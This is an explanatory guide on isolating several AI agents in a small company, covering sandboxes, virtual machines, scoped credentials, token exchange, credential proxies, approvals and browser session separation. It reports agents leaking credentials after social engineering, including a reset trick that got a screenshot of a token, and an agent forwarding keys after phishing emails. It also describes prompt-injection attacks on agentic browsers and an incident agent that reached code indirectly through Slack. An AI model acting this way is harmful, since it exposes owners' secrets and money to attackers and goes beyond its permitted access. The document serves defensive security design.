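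Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes a compromise for programmers, in which the agent stays in the developer's own session, but its tool calls and code can run in containers and Windows can filter its access to files and networks. The agent can work with the developer's usual setup, but only the filters restrict any part of it that runs outside a container.

A container gives the programs inside it a limited view of the computer, but it still uses the host's kernel. Small mistakes can undermine its isolation. Pirch and colleagues changed IronClaw's configuration and extracted NemoClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions for its model, despite the sandboxes. A container also needs limits on outgoing traffic. All four programs sent messages to people the attacker had chosen, and all except NemoClaw fetched an arbitrary web address.

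Virtual machines matter when an attacker might take over the operating system itself. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, which presents a design for company workspaces, describes which defenses would still work after increasingly deep attacks. After a prompt injection, the sandbox and the network limits still apply. If an attacker gains full control of the operating system inside the virtual machine, NVIDIA relies mainly on controls outside it. Staff can spot unusual traffic, stop the machine, rebuild it from a clean image and revoke the user's sign-in. Secrets stay safe only if the service that holds them runs outside the virtual machine. The design does not cover attacks on the software that runs the virtual machines.

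This is a plan and not a test, but it suggests the company could ask how many agents a single kernel flaw would expose. The flaw could expose all four agents if they run as separate users on one machine, but only one if each has its own virtual machine.

If a product shares everything within an account, separating agents requires a second account. On Grok Bot, a second user account has its own virtual machine, files and logins. But the agents still share access to a bank portal if the owner signs both machines in to it.

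The order of the six methods is only a rough guide. For example, a virtual machine that can open the owner's whole home folder protects less than two ordinary user accounts with private folders. Whichever method the owner chooses, the map should show what the agents still share.

### What separation costs

There are few measurements of the overhead that separation adds. Microsoft describes agent workspace as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations and says its memory and processor use scales with activity, but gives no figures. Benkovich and Valkov don't report startup times or memory use for Agyn. An owner has to measure both on the computer that will run the agents.

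Memory use depends on how many agents run at the same time. If one agent and its browser need m gigabytes and its boundary adds s, then k agents running together need

k × (m + s).

Giving an agent its own operating-system user adds almost no memory, but giving it its own virtual machine adds the memory for a second operating system. Suppose each agent uses 1.5 gigabytes and each virtual machine adds 1 gigabyte. Four agents in separate virtual machines need 10 gigabytes if they run together, but only 2.5 if they take turns.

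Benkovich and Valkov use this to keep costs down. Agyn stops an agent after five idle minutes by default and keeps its files. The next message starts a new copy with the same files attached, which means a wait at each start. Books could pay invoices once a day, so a one-minute wait wouldn't matter, but Inbox gets mail all day and should probably stay on.

Coordination may be a bigger burden than memory use. Four agents have 12 possible directions for a handover, since each can send work to the other three. Every direction in use needs a folder or message channel, a rule about what may pass and someone to fix it when it breaks. The company uses only one, from Inbox to Books, so separating its agents takes little work. Four agents writing a report together might use all 12.

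The owner also has to keep four browsers signed in and up to date. A second Grok Bot account presumably means a second subscription, since the product has paid plans. In the preview of agent workspace, Windows also did not go to sleep while Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, had an active conversation.

A simple design that the owner understands is usually safer than an elaborate one. Pirch and colleagues mostly used the recommended default settings, because stricter ones take expert knowledge that an average user can't be expected to have. An owner who creates four accounts and then makes them all administrators to get rid of an error message loses the benefit of separating them.

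### A procedure for choosing

The choice depends on whom the agents serve, what they read, what they can do that is hard to undo, and how often they pass work to each other.

1. List the people the agents serve. If some of them shouldn't have everything that the others have, give them separate gateways, product accounts or hosts.
2. Mark every agent that reads text from outsiders, including text that another agent passes on.
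3. Mark every power that is hard to undo, such as paying, publishing, sending messages or deleting files that have no backup. Treat access to secrets the same way, since nobody can make a stranger forget one.
4. Put a boundary between each agent from step 2 and every power from step 3 that its role doesn't need.
5. Look for agents that read outsiders' text and also need such a power. A boundary between agents can't solve this. Split the role, or have a person approve the action.
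6. Count the handovers that would cross each boundary. If they are few and have a fixed form, keep the boundary. If they are constant and free-form, it may be better to merge the two domains and take the dangerous power out, or have a person approve its use.
7. Choose the simplest means that would stop the failures the owner is worried about.

Separate operating-system users will stop most mistakes and most injected instructions. An agent that runs code written by strangers should have its own virtual machine, because that code can attack the kernel directly. An agent that reads strangers' text and has unrestricted shell access should also have its own virtual machine if the owner thinks the model could find a flaw in the kernel. People who don't trust each other need separate accounts or hosts.

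In the example, all four agents serve one company, so the first step doesn't require any separation. The next two steps give this result:

| Agent | Outsiders' text it reads | Powers that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Email | Sending mail in the company's name |
| Research | Web pages | None |
| Books | Invoices | Paying |
| Release | Third-party code | Publishing software and the website |

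Every agent reads something written by outsiders, and three of them each have a power that no other agent needs, so Step 4 leads to four domains. The software that the Release agent handles usually includes packages that other people wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions or hostile code in one. This risk is easy to miss because nobody sends Release messages.

If four domains are too many to look after, the owner should merge Inbox and Research first. Someone who hijacked Research through a web page might then be able to read the company's mail and write to its customers, but still couldn't use the bank portal directly or publish software. If Books obeyed a hostile invoice, a hijacked Inbox would have a total reach of four accounts instead of three. Merging Books with Release would be worse, because a single invoice could then give an attacker access to both the money and the website.

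Step 5 applies to Books. A person should approve any payment to a new supplier or to changed bank details. For Release, a person could approve each new version before it goes out.

The only handover across these boundaries is Inbox passing invoices to Books, and invoices have a fairly fixed form, so there is no reason to merge any domains at step 6. At step 7, each of Inbox, Research and Books can have its own operating-system user, with one folder where Inbox can save invoices and Books can read them. Release should have a virtual machine because it runs other people's code.

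The setup depends on the product. Grok Bot would need four user accounts. OpenClaw would need four gateways, with Release's on its own virtual machine and the rest under separate operating-system users. With agent workspace, the owner should deny the agents access to the six personal folders and share a single folder for invoices.

Books and Inbox could share a domain if a person made all the payments and Books only entered invoices, with no login for the bank. Someone could correct a wrong entry, so there would be much less danger. The owner would still have to accept that a hostile email might expose the company's accounts to a stranger.

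### When sharing everything is reasonable

Suppose three agents use a new cloud computer to prepare a market report. One collects public web pages, one drafts the text and one makes the charts. They pass drafts back and forth all day. The only account on the computer is a search subscription, and a person reads the report before anyone uses it.

Three agents that use the same public web pages to produce a report should share one security domain. An attacker who can fool one of them can probably fool the others with the same text. A hijacked agent could spoil the report or use up the search allowance, but it couldn't reach any money or private mail. Separating the agents would mean maintaining up to six handover paths, one in each direction between each pair, when there is almost nothing to protect.

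The group still needs a boundary. The same three agents would be a much greater risk on the owner's everyday computer, where the owner is already signed in to the bank portal and the mailbox. A separate virtual machine, such as the one Grok Bot gives each user, lets the agents share with each other without giving them access to the rest of the owner's files and accounts.

Logging in to one more account can change whether agents should share a domain. Suppose the owner signs in to the company mailbox so that the drafting agent can look up an old message. Because the agents share a browser, the one that reads strangers' web pages can now read and send the company's mail. The owner should repeat the procedure before adding an account to a shared computer. In this case, it would be easier to copy the old message into a file.

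## Giving each role its own accounts and credentials

Separate operating-system users keep Inbox out of Books's files, but a bank or mail service checks the account and credential, not the operating-system user. If the owner signs all four agents in everywhere with one personal login, each can still do anything online that the owner can. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, with credentials that cover its role and little else.

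### Three identities for an agent

An agent can use a person's login, in which case the service treats it as that person. It can use a service account, which belongs to a job and has its own permissions. Or it can have its own identity and also pass along the identity of whoever made the request, so the service receives both identities.

In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent's permissions should depend on whether it works for the business or for one person. An agent that does a job for the business gets its own identity, with permissions for that job. An agent that does a task for one person also gets its own identity, but each request names the person too, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Thakker would let an agent that sorts support tickets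 read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes infrastructure would carry the engineer's identity and could propose changes, but applying them would require the same review as a human's changes.

In symbols, if P(a) is the set of actions open to agent a and P(u) the set open to user u, then a working for u may do

P(a) ∩ P(u),

the actions that appear in both sets. Suppose the company hires a salesperson, Dana, who can ask Books for help.

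| Action | Books | Dana | Books working for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter invoices | Yes | No | No |
| Pay invoices | Yes | No | No |
| Edit the customer list | No | Yes | No |

Dana can't pay anyone through Books, and Books can't use Dana's access to the customer list. The owner may do all four things, so Books keeps all three of its own permissions when working for the owner. In a company with one owner, the second identity shows who asked but removes no access, and a plain service account works nearly as well. The second identity is worth adding when people with different permissions share an agent.

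The same rule can apply between agents. If Inbox asks Books to make a payment and the request carries Inbox's identity, the intersection of their rights doesn't include the right to pay. This is the drop in privileges that Willison and Bista proposed. The rule doesn't help when Books opens the invoice folder on its own schedule, because Books is then working for the owner, regardless of who wrote the invoice.

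Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, is wary of identities that combine an agent with a person. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), he says that everything Anthropic deploys uses either a service account with no human attached or a human's own credential. He thinks accountability gets ambiguous between the two, where an agent carries someone's identity into systems that the person isn't watching. A log can name both the agent and the person without showing whether the person wanted a particular payment. His objection is strongest for work that runs unattended. When someone asks a question and waits for the answer, there is little doubt about who is responsible.

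### The case for the user's own login

Grok Bot's Bots have no identity or credentials of their own. xAI's *Grok Bot security* reasonably argues that a Bot acting as the signed-in member can never have more access than that member, and that every action can be traced to a named person. There is also no separate machine account to set up, renew and audit.

The limit on access matters most in a company with many employees. If an assistant answers anyone's questions using a service account that can read every salary, an employee who can't open the salary file can ask the assistant instead. If the assistant uses the employee's login, it can't open the file either. When the employee leaves, ending their sign-in sessions also ends the Bot's. xAI makes one exception, for team-managed connectors, which may use team or service-account credentials and so aren't bound by the limit.

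But a person usually has far more access than any one role needs. The owner in the example has all six accounts, so an agent limited to the owner's access can still use all six.

Sharing the owner's credentials also makes it harder to tell who acted. If the bank's records show the owner's name, the payment could have come from the owner, Books or a hijacked Inbox. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned against giving agents personal credentials for this reason, and singled out financial transactions as needing proof of who acted. It raised the same concern about agents that run locally under a user's own account, because they can impersonate the user and have broad access.

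Thakker rules out borrowed logins for agents. In the most expensive agent incident he has seen this year, agents using one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. He doesn't explain the cause. A separate account with a spending limit could have capped the loss without locking the engineer out.

xAI doesn't insist on borrowed logins for everything. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* recommends scoped service accounts, meaning accounts limited to particular data and actions, where a service supports them. A personal login is easiest to justify for a short task that the person watches. Inbox runs all day with nobody at the keyboard, so it should have its own account.

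### Issuing a short-lived token

Anyone who copies the key to a scoped account can use it, possibly for years. A stolen token that expires in minutes does less damage. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without the account's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) extends it so that a program can exchange one token for another through an authorization server, the service that issues tokens.

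Suppose Dana asks Books which invoices are unpaid, and the accounting system supports token exchange.

1. Dana signs in and receives a token that identifies her. It can include a field called *may_act*, which names Books as allowed to act for her.
2. Books gets a token that identifies Books.
3. Books sends both to the authorization server, Dana's as the *subject token* and its own as the *actor token*. It names the accounting system as the destination and asks for permission to read invoices.
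4. The server authenticates Books, validates both tokens and applies its policy on what Books may do for Dana.
5. The server issues a new token.
6. Books presents the new token to the accounting system, which checks it and returns the list.

The new token could contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Dana | The person Books is working for |
| act | Books | The agent making the request |
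| aud | Accounting system | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | Read invoices | The permitted action |
| exp | Ten minutes from now | When the token stops working |

If Books sends only Dana's token, the server can issue a token that names Dana, but not one that names both Dana and Books. If it does, the accounting system can't tell Books from Dana. Jones and colleagues call this *impersonation*, and use *delegation* for a token that keeps the two identities separate. A product that uses token exchange can therefore still have the same attribution problem as a borrowed login.

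Token exchange doesn't guarantee that an agent can do only what both it and its user are allowed to do. The specification lets a token name both of them, but the server's policy determines what the token permits. An owner choosing a product should ask whether its server enforces this limit.

In a longer chain, such as when Inbox passes Dana's request to Books, the token can list Books as the current actor and Inbox as an earlier one. Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The accounting system therefore can't use Inbox's involvement as a reason to refuse, so the authorization server has to narrow the permissions at each exchange.

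Requesting one token for several services can also grant too much access, because the token covers every requested scope at every requested destination. If Books needs to read bank balances and write to the accounting system, a single token for both jobs would carry four permissions, including permission to write at the bank. Two separate tokens would each carry only the permission needed for one job.

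The specification's examples use token lifetimes of one minute and one hour. If a thief copies a token at a random moment, half its lifetime remains on average, so a one-hour token gives the thief about 30 minutes and a one-year key about six months. A short lifetime restricts a hijacked Books agent much less, because it can keep requesting new tokens from the server while it still has its own access.

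Binding a token to its holder makes a copy even less useful. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a standard that requires the sender to also prove that it has a private key. Thakker suggests tying a token to the machine or container that requested it. Neither measure protects the key the server uses to sign tokens, and a small company can do little about its providers' signing keys. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a case from the final guidance on protecting tokens that NIST (2026) published in September. Foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

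A bank or website host may not offer token exchange. The nearest substitute is a separate user or key for each role, with the narrowest permissions and the earliest expiry date that the service allows.

### Standards still in progress

Services don't yet agree on how to describe an agent in a token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that the *act* field has no consistent format across the main types of token, and that there is no specified way to show whether the actor is a person, a program or an agent. The format it proposes is an individual draft, so owners shouldn't expect products to follow it.

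NIST is working on the wider problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper, opened the project in February. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

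The post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles in October. As Biometric Update summarizes them, an agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and a traceable link to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should be involved when the stakes are higher. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST recommends combining measures against confused deputies, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgment.

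The principles support Thakker's view over Grok Bot's, but they are a starting point for design, and NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them. The NCCoE plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and it invites comments on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now have to use for AI.

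Individuals may wait longest for tools that give agents their own credentials. NIST observes that it may be hard for a consumer website to tell an agent from a human, especially when the agent has the human's password. It also notes that work on separate sign-in methods for agents is at an early stage, and it expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### What agents do with secrets they hold

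A scoped, short-lived credential can still leak if the agent can read it. Kirk and Daly (2026) tested this in *Phishing the agent* for Okta, which sells identity products. To learn how agents handle credentials and which prompts get around a model's safeguards, they ran OpenClaw agents on several language models and tried social engineering, direct instructions and instructions hidden in other content.

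| Model | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safeguards | The agent had a credential tool and had to fill in an enquiry form on a mock pie shop's website | It put its email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens in the email field |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The researchers told the agent to act as an IT helpdesk administrator, and the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some stored passwords | It retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it through the Telegram chat app |
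| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The agent had full access to the computer, and the attacker controlled the owner's Telegram account | It sent a screenshot that showed a refresh token |

Nobody attacked the agent in the pie shop test. Its only task was to complete the form, and its instructions did not include revealing credentials.

In the Sonnet 4.6 test, the attacker asked for a token but said that showing it in Telegram would be a security risk. The agent agreed and displayed it in a terminal window on the computer instead. The attacker then reset the agent and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The reset had erased the agent's record of what the window contained, so the agent was no longer cautious about sharing it.

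In another test, an agent gave out the refresh token for a Gmail account and then warned that the user should revoke it. Other agents resisted, and those running on Claude often noticed suspicious requests. One of these refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials in its conversation.

Kirk and Daly don't report how many times they ran each test or how often the agents failed, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how likely they are. The Telegram test also assumes that the attacker has already taken over the owner's account, which is a strong assumption. Clinton says attacks succeed less often as models improve, though the rate hasn't reached zero. An agent can't reveal a secret it never had, so Okta's main recommendation is useful even if attacks rarely succeed.

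### Adding credentials through a proxy

A credential proxy is a service that adds a credential to an agent's request so that the agent never sees it. If Books wants the bank balance, the request goes like this:

1. Books sends the request to the proxy without a bank credential.
2. The proxy identifies the sender, for example from a certificate that only Books can use.
3. The proxy checks whether Books may make this kind of request to this address.
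4. The proxy gets a credential for the bank, preferably a short-lived one.
5. The proxy adds the credential and sends the request.
6. The bank answers, and the proxy returns the balance to Books without the credential.

An attacker who gets the Books agent to print every file and setting it can read won't find a bank key, because a proxy adds the real tokens outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, handles connectors the same way when it runs remotely. This follows Clinton's rule that an agent's environment should never contain a credential worth stealing.

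Grok Bot also keeps connector tokens on its servers, and it can fill a saved password into a web page without passing the password to the model. But in Grok Bot app chats, a Bot can see a saved payment card's number and security code, and it can pay at a checkout without separate approval each time. xAI advises members who want to approve every payment not to save a card.

Step 2 is the easiest to leave out. If the company's proxy adds the right credential to any request from the computer, Inbox can request the bank balance just as Books does. No agent can read a key, but every agent can use all six accounts, as in a single domain. Such a proxy is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. With a separate list of permitted accounts for each agent, each agent can use only the accounts its role needs.

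Thakker lists other ways a proxy can go wrong. If it uses one shared credential for every agent, they all look the same in the service's logs. If it passes on the caller's own token, each service along the way could steal it. He also thinks that storing the secrets on the same host as the agent doesn't protect them. On a single computer, the owner should at least run the proxy under an operating-system account that no agent can use, though a kernel flaw could still expose everything the proxy stores.

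Agyn, the platform that Benkovich and Valkov built, combines separate identities with careful placement of secrets. If the company ran Books on it, the design would work as follows:

1. When a message for Books arrives, the platform starts its containers and creates a new certificate for it.
2. The certificate identifies Books at the start of each connection, before any application code runs.
3. A gateway passes that identity on, so each later service can tell that the request came from Books.
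4. Access policies let Books reach only the services on its list and refuse everything else.
5. The bank key goes into the container that runs the bank tool. The container that runs the agent doesn't get it.
6. When Books stops, the platform deletes the certificate.

A hijacked Inbox would have its own certificate, and the policies wouldn't let it use Books's bank tool. Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorized services, but they haven't tested this with attacks. One possible weakness is the local connection that Books's containers share. If the bank tool accepted any request over that connection, a hijacked accounting tool might be able to use the bank tool. Firm spending limits are also unfinished.

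The company can use the same idea without a platform of this size. It can run the program that connects to the bank under one operating-system user and Books under another, and have that program accept only a few kinds of request from Books.

### Connectors that serve more than one agent

A connector can put several agents back in the same security domain even when its token is well hidden. Grok Bot's Bots share files, browser sessions and command-line credentials, so an owner should assume that a connector on the account serves every Bot unless the settings show otherwise.

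Some products limit connectors by role and by action. In the business version of Claude, an administrator enables a connector, and each user then authorizes their own account. Administrators can also remove individual actions for a whole organization or for one role, for example by allowing an agent to draft documents but not send them. Clinton recommends removing the delete action if the greatest fear is that an agent will delete a database. He adds that an agent that can use an engineer's browser or command line may be able to delete the database anyway. The roles in these settings are groups of people, so agents that work for the same person may still have the same connectors.

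With OpenAI's workspace agents, one person's connection to an app can give other people access. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent that runs in ChatGPT can use the connection of the person who asks, where the app supports it. In the workplace chat service Slack, agents generally use a shared connection or one that the agent's builder set up, because Slack can't pause the work for each person to sign in.

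Suppose a finance manager builds a reporting agent that uses her own connection to the company's files, then adds it to a Slack channel with 20 members. Of the 20, only she is allowed to open the payroll folder. The other 19 can ask the agent about payroll, and unless something else stops it, the agent can open the folder to answer. If one of them asked the same question in ChatGPT, the agent would use that person's own connection, and the request would fail.

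A shared connection is safe to put in a channel only if it can't do anything that some member of the channel may not do. If C is the set of actions open to the connection, then

C ⊆ P(u) for every member u of the channel.

The finance manager should therefore replace her own connection with a service account that can open only the files everyone in the channel may see. Administrators can control who can publish agents with shared connections. They can also restrict the values an action accepts, for example to let an agent write in only one folder or email only one address.

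### Misuse of access that the role needs

Even with perfect scoping, each role can still misuse its own accounts. VPN Central's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation* describes a laboratory test by the security company Varonis, which used a synthetic mailbox. After receiving convincing phishing emails, an agent forwarded mock cloud keys and database login details to an outside Gmail address. A separate account for Inbox wouldn't have prevented this, because a mail agent has to be able to read and send mail.

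Such misuse is also hard to spot afterwards. An Enterprise Security Tech report on security guidance for agents describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts through actions that look legitimate in the logs.

A better model can find new uses for the same permissions. Anthropic has an agent that helps respond to security incidents and can read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025, the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived and asked a coding agent, over Slack, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Anthropic liked the result and made the practice routine.

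The incident agent had no direct access to the code, but it could reach the code by posting in Slack, which the coding agent also read. A map of what each agent could reach indirectly would have shown that path before the upgrade. Clinton advises setting limits on access and actions rather than relying on what the current model seems unable to do.

#### Approvals

When an action requires approval, it runs only if a person allows it. Grok Bot shows the proposed action and its inputs, and the user can allow it once, deny it or save a rule that allows similar actions. If the work began without the user, for example in a scheduled routine or after a message from another Bot, the request expires after about ten minutes and the action doesn't run. That is a safe default, though an expired request may still let the user choose to always allow the action. OpenAI's workspace agents also ask for approval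 by default before they change anything in a connected app, but the agent's builder can change this setting.

Pirch and colleagues warned that too many approval requests make people careless. NIST compares this to an attack that floods someone with login notifications until they accept one. If Books pays 200 invoices a month and ten have a new supplier or changed bank details, the approver will probably look more carefully at each request if asked about only those ten. The request should show the old and new account numbers side by side, because an approver who sees only the amount and the supplier's name can't spot a criminal's account number.

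Having the bank enforce the approval is safer still. Thakker's separation of proposing from applying works well for payments. If the bank supports it, Books can have a bank user that can pay suppliers on an approved list but can only prepare payments to anyone else. The owner releases those payments from an account that no agent can use. A hijacked Books can't skip the approval, whatever happens to the agent program.

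#### Network allowlists

A network allowlist specifies the sites an agent may contact and blocks the rest. Clinton calls it the strongest control against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has to send stolen data somewhere, and the attacker's server won't be on the list. The agent must not be able to change or bypass the list.

Thakker is less confident in allowlists, because approving a site means trusting the whole platform, and anyone can open an account on many platforms. An agent can also hide data in the address of a page it requests from an approved site. The Varonis test supports him, since the agent sent the secrets by email, which a mail agent's allowlist has to permit. In Okta's third test, the screenshot left through Telegram, the owner's normal way of talking to the agent. Allowlists work well against an unknown server but much less well against an attacker with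 an account on a service the agent needs.

If an administrator blocks Grok Bot's GitHub connector to keep Bots away from the company's code, a Bot can still open GitHub's website in the browser, where the member may already be signed in. xAI warns about this and says that administrators need both the connector policy and the network policy to close both paths.

Remote connectors send their requests from servers outside the Bot's computer, so an allowlist for the computer doesn't cover them until an administrator turns on a separate setting. Teams can instead list sites to block, but xAI describes that list as best effort, and a request to a site's IP address gets through. Only Enterprise customers have these network controls, and teams that don't set a policy allow every site.

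Thakker suggests checking whether one agent combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Research has the last two but no private data, so it can have broad access to the web. Inbox has all three. Its replies go to the same strangers who write to it, so no allowlist can keep it from answering an attacker. For the four agents, the limits could look like this:

| Agent | Accounts | Network | What a person approves |
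|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | A mail user that can read messages and write drafts | Mail service | Sending each reply, apart from fixed acknowledgements |
| Research | The search subscription | Open web | Nothing |
| Books | An accounting user that can enter invoices, and a bank user that can pay listed suppliers | Accounting system and bank | Payments to new suppliers or changed bank details |
| Release | A repository user that can propose changes, and a website user that can upload drafts | Repository, website host and a private store of checked packages | Each new version |

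The private package store follows Thakker's advice for coding agents. Allowlists often include public package sites because software needs them, which gives an agent a route to sites where strangers can publish. If approving every reply from Inbox takes too long, the owner could let it answer routine questions from fixed templates, which leave an attacker little room to extract other information.

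## Keeping browser sessions apart

Books now has its own bank user, which can pay only approved suppliers. But if Books signs in through a browser that Inbox also uses, Inbox can pay those suppliers too. The owner therefore has to separate the browser sessions as well as the accounts.

### How one login serves every agent

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, treats every request as new. On its own, it would make the bank ask for a password on every page. Cookies avoid this, and in a shared browser they work as follows:

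1. Books opens the bank portal, and a password manager fills in the password without showing it to Books.
2. The bank checks the password and any second factor, then sends back a session cookie.
3. The browser stores the cookie.
4. Inbox opens the bank portal in the same browser.
5. The browser sends the cookie with the request, and the bank shows Inbox the account.

Hiding the password from the agents makes it harder for them to leak it or try it on another site, but it doesn't keep Inbox out, because nobody needs the password after step 2.

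In Grok Bot's shared browser, xAI hides the password from the Bot that signs in, but every Bot on the account can then use the session. A Bot can read one-time codes emailed to a connected Gmail or Outlook mailbox, so these codes do little to keep Bots out. Resetting the computer doesn't reliably end the sessions, because a reset keeps saved logins.

### What the same-origin policy covers

Browsers have a strong rule for keeping websites apart, called the same-origin policy. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, so the bank portal and a supplier's website have different origins. The policy stops code from one origin from reading or changing another origin's pages, or reading its cookies. If an attacker's page embeds another site in a frame, the attacker's code can't read what is inside the frame.

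The same-origin policy restricts code in web pages but not the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent may be able to do the same, and a hostile page can try to direct the agent.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how much of this freedom seven browsers give their agents. The University of Washington researchers ran the tests by hand in late January and early February 2026. They put test pages on separate domains and asked each agent to summarize pages, read frames and tabs, and fill in text boxes. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas with and without its Agent Mode.

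| Browser agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Enters text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
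| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

An agent that can both read across origins and enter text can carry data from one site to another. In the researchers' attack, a user asks the agent to summarize a page that contains a frame from another origin. The page contains instructions to include the frame's contents in the summary and type it into a form, which automatically submits to the attacker. The attack worked on Atlas in Agent Mode, as did the reverse, in which a hostile frame stole data from the page around it. The hostile frame is the more realistic danger, because modern browsers and sites usually keep private data out of frames, while many pages embed advertisements.

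Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for the attack, but the researchers' simple injected instructions didn't work on them. Even in the Atlas test, the user's prompt had asked the agent to do what the page said. The study therefore shows what a successful injection could do, but it doesn't measure how often injections succeed. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because the report lacked a complete injection attack. The products may have changed since the tests.

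Every agent tested could also read pages as the signed-in user saw them, although Atlas in Agent Mode needed a setting for this. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords in fields that showed only dots. So a password manager hides a password from agents like these only if they can't read the field before the form is submitted.

The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. The researchers' project page, updated in April, advises only caution. It rates Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer.

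### From a hostile page to a signed-in account

The security company Trail of Bits attacked several unnamed agentic browsers. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides such a browser into four trust zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, the websites a user visits (each a separate zone) and the wider internet. It sorts unwanted movements between the zones into four classes.

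| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Outside text enters the chat | A web page contains an instruction |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat | The agent reads a bank balance |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat changes the user's state on a website | The agent signs the user in to an account |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat leaves in a request | The agent opens a web address that contains the balance |

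The damage usually comes from a combination, as in one attack that used INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. The attacker injected text instructing the agent to open a site where the user had already signed in, find the user's name and open a web address containing it. The agent's request automatically included the user's cookies, so the attacker didn't need a password or a flaw in the site.

Another attack used a link that signed the user in to the attacker's account. The agent opened the link while summarizing a page, and the user saw no sign of the change. If this happened in the accounting system, Books could enter the company's invoices in the attacker's account. Keeping Inbox out of Books's browser wouldn't help if Books opened the hostile page itself.

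Trail of Bits gives no success rates, but its attacks went further than the Washington study because they used working injections. For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. Let O be the set of origins whose content is in the chat.

| Origins in the chat | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| O is empty | Any |
| O = {x} | Only to x |
| O has two or more members | None |

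This rule would have stopped the theft of the user's name, because once the agent had read the attacker's text, it couldn't have contacted the signed-in site. But it would also stop Books from working. Trail of Bits counts each file as an origin, so Books couldn't open the bank portal after reading an invoice. The company would have to split the job. One session could read the invoice and record the supplier and amount, and a new session could pay after those details were checked.

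### Chrome's limits on where an agent may go

Google has built a less strict version of this idea into Chrome for its Gemini agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to origins related to its task. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from any other origin.

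When the agent tries to open a new origin, a separate check determines whether the origin is relevant to the task. This check doesn't receive untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also uses a list to identify certain sensitive sites, including banking sites, and asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens them.

The first version, in December 2025, tracked only the read-writable set. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading frames from other origins several weeks later. They also question how the check determines relevance and how well it resists hostile input. The model that proposes new origins has read the web pages, so a hijacked model could propose a plausible-sounding site.

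An attack can also stay within a relevant site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a hostile direct message, and when the user asked the agent for a summary, it collected contact names or pieces of other messages. Inbox has the same problem in webmail, where strangers' messages and the company's private mail share an origin.

More importantly for this company, Chrome's sets depend on the agent's task, not its role. If an email leads Inbox to treat paying a bill as its task, the bank portal becomes relevant. The owner needs a rule that bars Inbox from using the bank, whatever its task. The sets also restrict Chrome's own agent, but not every program that can control the browser.

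### Tabs, contexts, profiles, users and machines

Many agent programs control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which Google built for debugging websites. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a member of the Chrome DevTools team, explains that the protocol has no authentication. If Chrome has an open debugging port, any process on the computer can find it, connect, read all the cookies, attach to any tab and run code there. An owner comparing ways to separate sessions should therefore check both the stored cookies and this port.

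| Separation | Can another agent read the cookies? | Can it attach to the pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Tabs in one browser | It can use them without reading them, and read them through the debugging connection | Yes |
| Browser contexts | Yes, if it can connect to the browser | Yes, if it can connect to the browser |
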